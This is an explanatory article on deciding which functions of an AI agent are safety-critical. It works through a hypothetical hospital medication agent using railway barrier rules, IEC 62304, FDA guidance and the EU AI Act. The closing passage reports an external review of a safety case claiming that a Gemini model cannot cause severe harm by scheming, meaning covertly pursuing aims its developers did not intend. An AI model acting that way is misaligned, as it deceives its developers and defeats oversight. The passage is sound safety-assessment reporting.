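# Which functions of an AI agent are safety-critical: tests that ask whether a barrier would stop the harm

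## What makes a function safety-critical, and what a barrier is

Safety engineers call a function safety-critical when it needs the strictest assurance a developer can give, because its failure could lead to serious harm. The term comes from aircraft, railways, reactors and medical devices, and engineers apply it to software as readily as to hardware. They have applied it more recently to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people by reading records, sending messages and changing settings in other systems. An agent may perform dozens of functions, and a fault could waste a few minutes or kill someone, depending on the function. Engineers have several tests for identifying the safety-critical functions, but these tests give different results.

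### Why engineers sort functions at all

No system is perfectly safe, so the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. Risk here combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Commercial jets had 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

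Reaching such levels takes an enormous amount of work. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the study, said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems would like an error rate of one in a billion. Testing alone cannot close that gap. If trials are independent and resemble real use, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails less than once in a thousand uses, and about three billion to show that it fails less than once in a billion.

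The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, does not require such measurements for software. It says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine. Developers instead assign each function to one of five classes, which sets its level of rigour, meaning the amount of analysis, testing and review it must receive. For functions in the first class, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. The second class omits the code analysis, and the third also omits the design analysis. The fourth requires only safety-specific testing, and the fifth, for functions with no bearing on safety, requires none of this work. A manager who wants to skip required work must record the decision and prepare a formal acceptance of the corresponding risk, which is "High"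 for the first class.

*SWE-205*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, requires tests to cover 100 per cent of the code in a safety-critical component and limits the component's cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, to 15. Developers can depart from either rule only with a risk assessment that explains why. Neither rule applies easily to a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than from branches that tests could cover. In an agent, the rules would therefore apply mainly to the ordinary program around the model. Many industrial standards use a scale of safety integrity levels (SILs). The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft.

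Labeling a function safety-critical therefore creates a lot of work, and a developer who labels every function this way will leave the same few reviewers too little time for each one to catch many problems.

### From a failure to an injury

A function is one thing the agent does that an engineer can describe and that can fail by itself, such as "write a medication order". It fails when it does the wrong thing, does it at the wrong time, or does nothing when it should act, even if no part has broken. NASA's software safety guidebook quotes Nancy Leveson of MIT as saying, "Software does not fail – it just does not perform as intended." The remark fits language models fairly well, because a model that misreads a patient's weight is running as it always does.

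A hazard is a state of the system, between the failure and the injury, that can lead to harm under plausible conditions. For example, a pump running too fast is a hazard, and the resulting injury to the patient is the accident. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) adopts a broader definition from Leveson, which refers to "worst-case" conditions in the environment. With some imagination, one can find a worst case for almost any state, even a typing error in a letter. Requiring "plausible" conditions keeps the list of hazards short enough to work through, but somebody has to judge what is plausible, and with a new kind of system there is little experience to judge from.

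A barrier is a device, system or procedure that stops a failure from causing harm, or limits the harm. European railway law has a similar definition. ERA's *Barrier*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, defines a barrier as a technical, operational or organisational measure outside the system under assessment that makes a hazard less frequent or its consequences less severe. Whether something counts as a barrier therefore depends on where the assessor draws the system's boundary. If a vendor sells an agent together with a program that checks it, and the assessor treats the whole product as the system, the checker is not a barrier under this definition. UIC's *Common Safety Barrier Definitions to Improve Safety and Interoperability*, from the International Union of Railways, adds that an organisation or a person within it must be responsible for the barrier. That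 seems wise, because a barrier that nobody is responsible for can stop working for months before anyone notices.

Whatever made the function fail must also not disable an independent barrier or give it false information. In an example from NASA, software monitors a pressure sensor on a pressurised vessel and closes a valve to stop the inflow of gas when the reading passes a threshold. If the software misses the rise, or the valve stays open, a mechanical relief valve opens once the pressure becomes critical. The relief valve responds to the pressure itself, so a software bug cannot affect it. A processor failure would disable both the software and any backup program on the same processor, so for that kind of failure NASA wants the control on another processor. NASA requires two independent controls for each cause of a critical hazard and three for each cause of a catastrophic one. Independence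 is harder to establish with AI agents, because a barrier may receive the same false information as the function it guards.

Barriers also explain the distinction between safety-critical and safety-related functions, which is often confused. In much of safety engineering, a function is safety-related rather than safety-critical if its failure can cause harm only in combination with another failure or a human error. The Department of Defense instead uses "safety-related" for functions whose failure has marginal or negligible consequences, such as an injury that makes someone miss a day of work. If a function's failure can kill a patient, but only when a nurse also misses a warning, the function is safety-related under the first definition but safety-critical under the military's general definition, which is based on the severity of the outcome. The first definition is the useful one for questions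 about barriers, so it helps to use "safety-related" only in that sense.

### An agent in a hospital

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system that produces text. A person gives the agent a task, and the model writes out what to do, one step at a time. To use an outside program, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names the program and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software picks out the request, runs it and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Some tool calls only read information, such as a laboratory result, while others change something, such as the status of an order.

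What an agent can damage depends largely on its tools. The same model may draft a letter and set a pump, so a single label for "the agent" would be too strict for the first job or too lax for the second. This is why engineers usually split a system up before rating it. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US armed services' software safety authorities, has engineers break the system into functions, document what follows if each one fails, rate the severity of those consequences, and only later assign a criticality to each software function.

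A hypothetical agent helps care for hospital patients on intravenous medicines. Some of these patients have an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. The agent performs six functions.

| | Function | Tool call | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Reads the patient's weight and test results | Reads the hospital record | Takes a weight in pounds for kilograms |
| F2 | Computes a dose | None; the model does the sum in its own text | Misplaces a decimal point |
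| F3 | Writes the order | Adds an entry to the medication system | Enters it for the wrong patient |
| F4 | Changes the rate of a connected infusion pump | Sends the pump a new rate | Leaves the old rate running after a doctor has cut the dose |
| F5 | Alerts a clinician to dangerous readings | Sends a message | Sends nothing |
| F6 | Drafts the discharge letter | Saves a document | Omits a medicine that the patient must go on taking |

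Unlike the other functions, F5 exists to bring someone to the patient when their blood pressure collapses, which the agent does not cause. A function can therefore be a barrier itself, and Diemert and Weber allow for this by counting a function as safety-critical if it might "fail to mitigate" the effect of a hazard or an accident.

Three protections surround the agent. A pharmacist checks the orders that F3 writes, but only during the day, so orders written at night take effect without that check. The pharmacist also does not see rates that F4 sends straight to the pump. The pump rejects any rate above a maximum set for each drug, but that maximum does not depend on the patient's weight. A second language model reviews each tool call before it runs and can block it. It also receives the data that the agent has read.

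NASA lists similar controls for hazards that software causes: hard stops on a robotic arm, a second processor that checks the first and intervenes, and an operator who sees a violation on a display and ends the process. A 2012 Department of Defense standard ranks ways of reducing risk by effectiveness. Removing the hazard by design comes first, then altering the design, then engineered features and devices, then warnings. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and the standard advises against relying on these alone where someone could die. In this ranking, the pump's limits are an engineered device and the pharmacist's check is a procedure. The reviewing model would presumably count as an engineered feature, since it interrupts the sequence of events, though the standard did not rank language models.

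All six of the agent's functions run on the same model. NASA treats harmless software as safety-critical when it shares a computer with safety-critical software, unless developers have partitioned the two, because the harmless part could lock up the machine or overwrite memory. An agent's functions can interfere with each other in a similar way, because text the model read while drafting a letter may still be in its context when it sets a pump. The hospital could run the letter-writing in a separate session with no access to the pump. Without such separation, an engineer who gives the letter-writing a lower classification than the pump-setting has to explain why a fault in one cannot spread to the other.

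### Where the tests part

Crediting a barrier means lowering a function's classification because a barrier is there to stop the harm. The railway test credits barriers, so anyone who applies it to F4 has to examine the pump's dose limits closely. Diemert and Weber count a function as safety-critical if its misbehaviour might contribute to a hazard, even when there is a barrier. The Department of Defense defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure will "directly result" in a mishap of one of the two most serious kinds. Its list of definitions doesn't include "directly", so an engineer could argue either way about whether a failure that a pharmacist would normally catch meets the definition.

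The tests also differ in whether they give a yes-or-no answer or a position on a scale. Under NASA's handbook entry, software is safety-critical if it meets any of five criteria, such as causing a hazardous condition or controlling one. The military's five-step scale lets a developer set stricter requirements for some dangerous functions than for others. A yes-or-no label is easier to apply and audit, but much depends on exactly where the line is drawn.

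The safety-critical label can apply to a single function or to a whole sequence of them. The armed services' guide assigns a criticality to each software function. Under NASA's guidebook, if a person must shut down a machine when it gets too hot, all the software that reads the sensor, converts the units and displays the result is safety-critical. The choice is pressing for agents because they make sequences of tool calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. Suppose a patient weighs 60 kilograms, which is 132 pounds, and F1 reads the 132 as kilograms. For a drug dosed by weight, F2 calculates correctly from that figure and gets 2.2 times the right dose, F3 writes that dose into a well-formed order, and F4 sets the pump to match. Three of the four functions worked as designed on the input they received, and the engineer must decide whether to classify each function alone or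 the whole sequence together.

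## The view that a function is critical only if no outside barrier stands behind it

European railway law sets numerical targets for failures that can "lead directly" to a fatal accident. In *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*, Jovicic (2017) takes "directly" to mean that no effective barrier outside the system could prevent the accident. The EU Agency for Railways published the guide to explain a 2015 regulation. The guide is unusually exact about when a barrier makes a function less critical, but it has no legal force, and developers may show in other ways that a risk is acceptable, for instance by following an established code of practice.

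The argument for this view starts from the fact that a failure hurts people only if it leads to an accident. An axle counter, for example, shows whether a stretch of track is empty. One counting head adds the axles that enter, another subtracts the axles that leave, and an evaluation unit reports the track clear when the count reaches zero. If one head miscounts, the unit can detect the error from the other head's figures, so the strict safety target applies to the axle counter as a whole and not to each head. A railway that rated each head as if it alone kept trains apart would pay for two components of the highest grade when two cheaper ones and a reliable comparison would be enough.

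The same function can also be critical on one railway line and not on another. Automatic train protection applies the brakes when a train is about to go further than permitted. On a driverless line nothing else would stop the train, so the equipment has to meet the strictest target by itself. On a conventional line a driver must also obey the signals beside the track, and the target applies to the equipment and the driver together. An engineer therefore can't tell from a function's code alone whether it is critical. If a hospital moves an agent to a ward without a pharmacist, some of the agent's functions may become critical even though the software is the same.

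### From a failure to a target

The guide's flowchart starts with a hazard that arises when one function fails. The engineer decides whether the hazard could plausibly lead to harm and, if so, whether the harm follows directly. Jovicic tells engineers to leave out far-fetched worst cases, but also to disregard good luck. For example, a derailment counts as an accident that could kill several people, even though most derailments do not.

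If the harm does follow directly, the target depends on how many people the accident would typically endanger and how many it could kill. If it would endanger many people and could kill several, the function may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous running. If it would endanger very few people, typically five at most, and could kill at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷, or once in about 1,140 years. A developer may use the 10⁻⁷ target for a full train if it runs so slowly that several deaths are not plausible, but must record the reasons and submit them to an independent assessor. If the worst plausible outcome is a non-fatal injury, neither target applies and the developer needs another criterion.

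When something outside the system could prevent the accident, the engineer applies the same target to the function and that barrier together. The function itself then gets a looser requirement, and how much looser depends on how well the barrier works.

These rates cover random hardware failures, such as a component that burns out. The European railway standards treat software integrity as unquantifiable, so developers pair each rate with a safety integrity level (SIL 4 for 10⁻⁹, SIL 2 for 10⁻⁷) that governs how they specify, write and check the code. A language model that misreads a patient's weight has not suffered a random hardware failure, so a hospital could not show that its agent meets a rate of 10⁻⁷ by adding up component failure rates. The ratios between the rates are still useful. A barrier that stops 99 failures in 100 relaxes the target a hundredfold, which is the difference between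 SIL 4 and SIL 2.

### What an engineer may count as a barrier

A barrier must meet several conditions before it can lower a classification. It must lie outside the system under assessment, as in the agency's glossary, and Jovicic also wants assurance that it is suitably independent. European law never counts people as part of a technical system, so a driver or a pharmacist is always outside it. A spare sensor within the equipment is an internal barrier, which may allow the designer to use less reliable parts but does not change the target for the function as a whole.

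Somebody must also have put the barrier there on purpose. It can have other uses, and an engineer may credit it for a job it was not designed to do if someone demonstrates that it does that job. Human action counts only if a documented procedure requires it, so the engineer may not credit staff or passengers who would merely be expected to step in.

Examples that industry bodies supplied for the guide show how strict this is. If the equipment fails to detect that a set of points is in the wrong position, the train may survive because the points happen to lie straight, or the driver may distrust a green signal that is obviously wrong, but neither possibility counts as a barrier. If the warning lights at a level crossing fail, a motorist or the train driver could still notice the danger. The analysts consider this luck, because both people trust the automation and have no experience of such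 a rare failure. The argument seems at least as strong for a nurse who has watched an agent write a thousand correct orders.

The developer must then record the barrier as a condition of using the system and establish who is responsible for it, and someone must monitor whether it works as well as the analysis assumed. Normally the barrier should be present at all times. If it is present only some of the time, the analysis must cover its absence, and the railway must reach the required level of safety even without it.

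### The test as a statement about cut sets

Engineers can state the same test more formally with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together are enough to cause the accident, but would not be if any one were removed. On the view that credits barriers, a function is critical if and only if its failure alone is a minimal cut set. On the driverless line, {equipment fails to brake} is a minimal cut set, so the train protection equipment is safety-critical. On the conventional line, the set is {equipment fails to brake, driver ignores the signal}, so the equipment is only safety-related.

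An advantage of this view is that two engineers who start from the same fault tree will reach the same answer, but they may disagree about what belongs in the tree. A failed detector for overheating wheel bearings does no harm while the bearings stay cool. If overheating counts as one of the failures in the set, no warning device could be critical on its own, and the agent's alerts to clinicians (F5) would not be critical either. Jovicic still holds the detector to a strict standard. In a worked example, the 10⁻⁹ target applies to the combination of an overheated bearing and a driver who gets no warning. Bearings overheat once in 100,000 hours, so the detector and its warning lamp may miss only about one overheating in 10,000. For a function like F5, it makes sense to leave the patient's collapse out of the set and treat it as a circumstance that the function exists to deal with.

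The cut-set test also does not account for how well a barrier works. A barrier that fails half the time still increases a cut set from one failure to two. The guide's definition requires an "effective" barrier, and judging effectiveness takes some arithmetic.

### How much credit a barrier earns

Let T be the target rate for the accident, per hour, and let p be the probability that the barrier fails to stop a given failure of the function. If the barrier and the function fail independently, the function may fail up to T/p times per hour. For an accident that could kill one patient, T is 10⁻⁷ on the railway scale. With a barrier that misses one failure in 100, the function may fail at 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in about 11 years. Without the barrier, the limit would be once in about 1,140 years.

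This credit shrinks quickly if the barrier is sometimes absent or shares a weakness with the function:

| Barrier | Chance that a failure gets past it | Tolerable failure rate of the function, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Misses 1 failure in 100, always present | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, but 1 failure in 10 also disables the barrier | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Misses 1 in 100 when present, absent half the time | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

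If just a tenth of the failures also disable the barrier, most of the credit for the barrier is lost, and more careful checking would restore little of it. Even a barrier that caught every other failure would raise the tolerable rate only to 10⁻⁶. The calculation also assumes that someone soon notices when the barrier itself has broken.

If an agent writes 20 orders an hour, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous order in two million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about six million orders without a dangerous error. Without the barrier, it would take 600 million. Neither test is practical, though a large group of hospitals might write roughly six million orders over some years.

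Such calculations can easily go wrong, as an industry example in Jovicic suggests. A locomotive's master controller, which the driver uses to call for power, could demand power at the wrong moment and cause an accident for which the target is 10⁻⁹. The analysts count three barriers. They assume that two brake-pressure sensors each work 90 per cent of the time and that a brake controller with its power supply works half the time. They multiply the chances of failure, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, and conclude that the master controller may fail at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. By their own description, however, the brake controller cuts the power when a sensor detects braking. If the sensors can act only through the brake controller, and it can act only on their signal, then protection requires the brake controller and at least one sensor to work. That happens 0.99 × 0.5 = 49.5 per cent of the time, so the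 tolerable rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a hundredth of the analysts' figure.

Engineers still use this method for automation that replaces people. Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, applied it to driverless-train software for a European research programme. They used the same two targets for fatal accidents to set an initial tolerable rate for each dangerous failure, ignoring barriers, and then set a final rate that took barriers into account. They assumed the barriers were fully independent of the software. Railways had designed these barriers for trains with drivers, so the team had to reassess how well they would work without one. Even train protection, which the team treated as complete control over speeding, depends on people entering its data correctly. The method does not always produce lenient results. The team could not confirm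 the designers' assumption that the module that drives the train needs only the lowest grade of integrity.

### Similar rules for train parts and medical software

European law also requires a list of the safety-critical components in a rail vehicle. According to the European standards committee CEN's *Guide for identification and management of Safety Critical Components for railway vehicles* (2021), a component belongs on the list if a single failure has a credible potential to lead directly to a serious accident. A serious accident is a collision or derailment that kills someone, seriously injures at least five people or does at least two million euros' worth of damage, or another accident on the same scale that affects railway safety. The design targets also use the phrase "lead directly", but they attach failure rates to it and the guide does not. The guide also covers accidents that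 only damage property, which the targets leave out.

Aviation once relied on a similar single-failure rule, but its rules now weigh likelihood against severity. Kyriakopoulou (2017), in *"Safety Critical Components" in railways*, an early draft by a trainee at the rail agency, objects that a single-failure rule ignores how often the failure happens, and sees little value in the safety-critical label when the failure is very unlikely to cause an accident. The objection is fair for hardware with a long record, but it is nearly circular for software, because a developer can be confident that a software failure is rare only after doing the careful work that the label requires.

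The rule for medical software is closer to the hospital agent's case. As amended in 2015, IEC 62304, the international standard for developing such software, sorts software systems into three classes. Software is in class C if it can contribute to a hazardous situation that leaves an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury, even with risk controls outside the software. It is in class B if the remaining risk is unacceptable but the possible injury is not serious. It is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the outside controls make the risk acceptable.

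A good enough outside control can therefore move software from class C straight to class A, however severe the harm it could otherwise cause. But if a pharmacist caught only half of the agent's fatal errors, the remaining risk would hardly be acceptable and the software would stay in class C, even though the pharmacist would count as a barrier in the cut-set test. The medical standard also counts more outcomes as severe than the railway targets do, since "serious injury" includes permanent damage and injuries that need treatment to prevent such damage. Its classes apply to a software system, so an agent whose six functions run as one system would take the class of its most dangerous function.

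### The agent's medication orders and pump rates

No law holds hospitals to the railway targets, but the test also applies to the hospital agent. F3 writes medication orders, and during the day a pharmacist checks them. The pharmacist is outside the software, and the hospital introduced the check to catch wrong orders. If a written procedure requires the check, the engineer can count it as a barrier, and a fatal order then occurs only if both the agent and the pharmacist make an error.

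At night there is no such check. A nurse who gives the drug might notice that the dose looks large, but unless a procedure requires nurses to check doses, the hospital would be relying on luck. The reviewing model receives the same data as the agent, so its independence is doubtful. If we leave it out, the agent's failure alone is a minimal cut set, which makes F3 critical.

Averaging over day and night does not avoid this result. If the agent writes half of its orders at night, the last row of the table applies and a hundredfold credit shrinks to about twofold. The guide would not permit the averaging anyway, because the required level of safety must hold while the barrier is absent. Treating daytime and night-time orders as two separate functions doesn't help either, because the same model writes both and would need the stricter assurance to write orders at night.

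It would work better for the hospital to change the arrangement. It could hold the agent's night orders until a pharmacist releases them, or let the agent write orders only while a pharmacist is on duty. The barrier would then be present whenever the function ran, and F3 would become safety-related. Urgent medicines can't wait until morning, so a doctor would have to order those, or a pharmacist would have to be on call.

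The right target also depends on how many people are at risk. One bad order endangers one patient, which corresponds to the 10⁻⁷ target. But a fault that made the agent read every weight in pounds as kilograms could affect a whole ward in one night, which would be a good reason to use the stricter target.

F4, which changes the rate of an infusion pump, is critical for another reason. The pump's maximum rate applies day and night and is set in a separate device, but it stops only some of F4's errors. Suppose a drug runs at 0.1 millilitres per hour for each kilogram of body weight, and the pump accepts rates up to 20 millilitres per hour so that it can treat patients of up to 200 kilograms. A patient who weighs 60 kilograms (132 pounds) needs 6 millilitres per hour. The pump refuses the request if the agent misplaces the decimal point and asks for 60, but it accepts a request for 13.2 if the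 agent reads the weight as 132 kilograms. The maximum also doesn't help when the agent leaves an old rate running after a doctor has cut the dose, because the pump receives no new request to reject. The pharmacist does not see these rates, so a wrong rate below the maximum can harm the patient without any other failure.

An engineer should match a barrier to particular failures, not to a whole function. The engineer can credit the pump's maximum with stopping tenfold errors but not wrong rates that look reasonable, so F4's rating depends on the errors that nothing stops. If nine in ten dangerous rates exceeded the maximum, the engineer could calculate a tenfold credit, but the hospital would need evidence for that figure, and a new version of the model could change it. A pump that set its limit from the patient's weight, entered by a nurse, would help more. It could reject the 13.2, though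 the old rate would keep running.

### When the barrier disappears

If a function is labelled non-critical because a barrier stands behind it, the label becomes wrong once the barrier is gone. A hospital that cuts its pharmacists' hours or buys pumps without dose limits weakens or removes a barrier behind F3 or F4, and the agent's developer may never hear about it. This is one reason some engineers prefer to classify functions before they count barriers.

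Jovicic answers this problem by making the barrier a condition of using the system. The developer enters the barrier in the hazard record, which lists the hazards and the measures against them, and ideally agrees on it with the people who will operate the system. Someone then monitors, at each site where the system is used, whether the barrier is still as effective as the analysis assumed.

Suppose the hospital has a pharmacist release every order. The entry would name who is responsible for the check and give the miss rate the analysis allows, which is one error in 100. To test that figure, the hospital could mix wrong orders for fictitious patients into the pharmacists' queue. The pharmacists would have to catch about 300 of them in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they miss fewer than one in 100.

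A record only helps if people act on it. Foreste and colleagues report that an earlier project gave its list of hazards to the designers of the driverless-train system but had little further contact with them, and that some of the gaps it had found were still open in the later specification. Those were specialists working on related projects, whereas a software vendor and a hospital may have much less contact. CEN explains that a designated body has to keep a rail vehicle's maintenance file up to date throughout the vehicle's life. A hospital could give someone the same duty for its record of the conditions under which it uses an agent.

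Even with good monitoring, a function's correct classification changes as soon as a barrier disappears, and the existing evidence doesn't cover the new classification. A developer who tested F3 as a safety-related function can't supply the missing analysis before the next shift. The condition of use should therefore state in advance what happens when the barrier is out of action, and the safest rule is to stop the function. The medication system should enforce that rule, because if the agent enforced it, a single fault could cause the agent both to produce a bad order and to skip the check.

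## The view that a function should be classified by its possible harm before barriers are counted

Some engineers and regulators classify a function by the harm its failure could plausibly do if nothing stopped it, and use that classification to set the level of rigour. They count barriers afterwards, when the engineer works out how much risk remains and whether the system is safe enough to use. They do this because a barrier can be removed without changing the function. If the hospital's pharmacists stop checking orders, F3 can still do the same harm to a patient.

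The main argument for classifying by possible harm first is that people tend to assume barriers work without proving it. The analysts of the locomotive controller gave their barriers about a hundred times too much credit, in an example meant to show how the method works. A developer also has a motive to be generous, because each credited barrier reduces the developer's work and someone else has to maintain it. A vendor that sells one agent to 200 hospitals knows what a tenfold overdose can do, but it can't know which of them have a pharmacist on duty at night.

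An engineer also has to know how much harm a function could do before deciding how reliable its barrier must be. A check that misses one error in 100 is good enough for spelling mistakes but not for fatal doses. So even someone who plans to count barriers in the classification has to rate the function without them at some point, and may as well do that first.

Under this view, the hospital pays for both rigorous work on the function and the barrier behind it. If the barrier is excellent, much of the work on the function is wasted.

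### How regulators and engineers put harm first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this order for software in medical devices. In its 2023 guidance on device software, the agency asks manufacturers for fuller documentation if a failure or flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. It tells them to assess that risk before they apply any risk controls. The fuller documentation includes a detailed design specification and records of tests on the separate parts of the software.

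Because IEC 62304 classification takes outside controls into account, a dosing program could be in the standard's lowest class and still need the FDA's fuller documentation. The two schemes don't quite contradict each other, since the FDA's level determines what a manufacturer should submit, while the IEC class determines how the manufacturer should develop the software.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) also start from unprotected risk, at least in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The engineer estimates how often the accident would happen without protective functions, then divides by the tolerable rate to get the factor by which protection must cut the risk. For a protective function that has to act less than about once a year, a factor between 100 and 1,000 corresponds to SIL 2, and one between 10,000 and 100,000 to SIL 4.

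Suppose F3 writes 20 orders an hour, and one order in a million would kill the patient if nobody stopped it. That is 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, or one death about every six years. To reach the railway target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, protection has to cut the risk by a factor of 200. A pharmacist who misses one fatal order in 100 cuts it by a factor of 100, so the remaining risk is still twice the target.

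This method gives the pharmacist as much credit as the railway method does, but it starts with a figure for F3 alone, so anyone who doubts the pharmacist can see how much depends on the check. However, IEC 61508 attaches the SIL to the protective function, not to the function that creates the danger. So although the standard supports estimating the unprotected risk first, it doesn't settle what label F3 should get.

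### Safety components in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed safety requirements for developers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. Article 3(14) defines a safety component, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended that definition in July.

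Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute has republished in full, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, even if the provider (the company that supplies the system) intended it for another purpose.

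The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that qualify by purpose and by failure. A camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell qualifies by purpose. An AI system that times a lift's doors qualifies by failure because the doors could injure someone, even if the system is only meant to make the lift run efficiently. Lane assistance in a car qualifies even if the maker sells it as a comfort feature, since it could steer the car into a collision. A system that aims a crop sprayer to save chemicals also qualifies, because it may fail to allow for people nearby. A program that recommends music in a connected toy doesn't qualify, because a bad recommendation doesn't injure anyone.

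A provider has a lot of control over whether its system qualifies by purpose, because it writes the instructions and sales materials that state the purpose. It has less control over whether the system qualifies by failure, because the Commission would look at the system's architecture and the effects of its failures.

### Whether the Commission would count a barrier

The Commission gives no explicit rule on barriers or redundancy in its guidance on products, and its remarks support arguments both for and against counting them. For example, software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance qualifies "if the product is designed in a way that" a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A manufacturer could argue that its product is not designed that way because a separate detector shuts off the gas. The Commission also wants the danger to be real in the context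 of the product, not just theoretical.

The Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard. Since a hazard comes before the accident, a failure can increase the hazard even when a barrier later prevents the injury. The Commission's examples include a failure that lets a hazardous operation go ahead, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The draft is firmer about human involvement in its guidance on the AI Act's other high-risk category, a list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), human involvement in a decision does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, because the law requires human oversight of systems already in that class. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the same draft, explains that human involvement can't change what a system is for.

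That reasoning applies only partly to safety components, because a pharmacist can't change the purpose of F3 but can change what happens when F3 fails. The draft offers some support for ignoring barriers when classifying functions, but it contains no rule that says to do so.

The draft may also change. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and the consultation closed in July, but Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had still not adopted a final version. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The draft quotes the definition as it stood before July, but the amendment wrote the Commission's reading of "safety function" into the law.

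The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to safety components and regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates by a year or more, partly because the technical standards were late. Standards bodies had published only one of those standards by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated that month. Most systems on the market before the duties start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so a vendor that replaces an agent's underlying model could trigger the duties.

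### The agent's alerts to clinicians

The AI Act classifies AI systems, not an agent's individual functions, and it would apply to the hospital agent only in some cases, such as if the vendor sold it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. But an engineer can still apply the wording of Article 3(14) to one function at a time.

F5 alerts a clinician to dangerous readings, so it qualifies as a safety function by its purpose. The first item on the Commission's list of safety functions is monitoring for situations that may lead to physical harm, which F5 does. Because F5 qualifies by purpose, the engineer doesn't have to work out what would happen if it failed.

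F5 already qualifies by its purpose, so nobody needs to show that its failure would cause harm. On most days it wouldn't, since nobody is worse off if F5 stops working at noon and every patient stays stable until midnight. Even when a patient does deteriorate, a vendor could argue that the illness caused the harm, not F5's failure. The Commission's wording probably rules out that argument, since it covers failures that leave a product in an unsafe state or prevent a protective response.

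The vendor states the purpose, which creates an obvious loophole. It could describe F5 as a convenience that saves nurses a walk to the monitor. The July amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor who relabelled F5 would therefore still have to argue about what happens when it fails. The Commission also rejects disclaimers in the terms of service when a provider's marketing promotes the use they rule out.

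The second language model also qualifies by purpose, because the hospital uses it to review tool calls and block dangerous ones. On this view, adding an AI barrier gives the hospital another function that needs the strictest assurance, so putting a second model behind F4 may not save the developer any work.

### Which harms count

Classifying functions by possible harm requires a list of harms, and the tests use different lists. The railway targets concern accidents that kill people, while the top class in IEC 62304 also covers serious injury. The Commission includes property damage, illness, injury, temporary impairment, and psychological trauma that makes ordinary activities much harder. It excludes damage to reputation, purely financial loss, small drops in service and inconvenience. The definition of a safety component sets no minimum severity, so an injury that heals in a week might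 be enough.

The definition covers property, but the new paragraph that brings dangerous convenience and optimisation software back in refers only to health and safety. An optimiser that could burn out an unattended machine but couldn't hurt anyone may therefore still fall outside the definition.

Lost data is harder to classify, and the Commission doesn't discuss it. If an agent deleted a patient's allergy record, lawyers could debate whether the record was property, but the next doctor might prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Lost data in a hospital often leads to physical harm, so a function that can delete it qualifies as a safety component whether or not the data is property. The worst that an agent handling a company's accounts can do may be to wipe a database or pay the wrong supplier a few million euros. If the only harm is financial, its functions are not safety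 components.

It seems sensible to exclude financial harm from the safety-critical label, at least in a hospital. If billing errors and overdoses carry the same label, the same reviewers have to divide their time between them. A company can give its payment functions a separate label and threshold, but it should choose both before classifying any functions. Otherwise people will be tempted to pick the list of harms that gives the answer they want.

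### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

An external review of a frontier AI model did take money into account. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months examining that argument, with little contact with the company.

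DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

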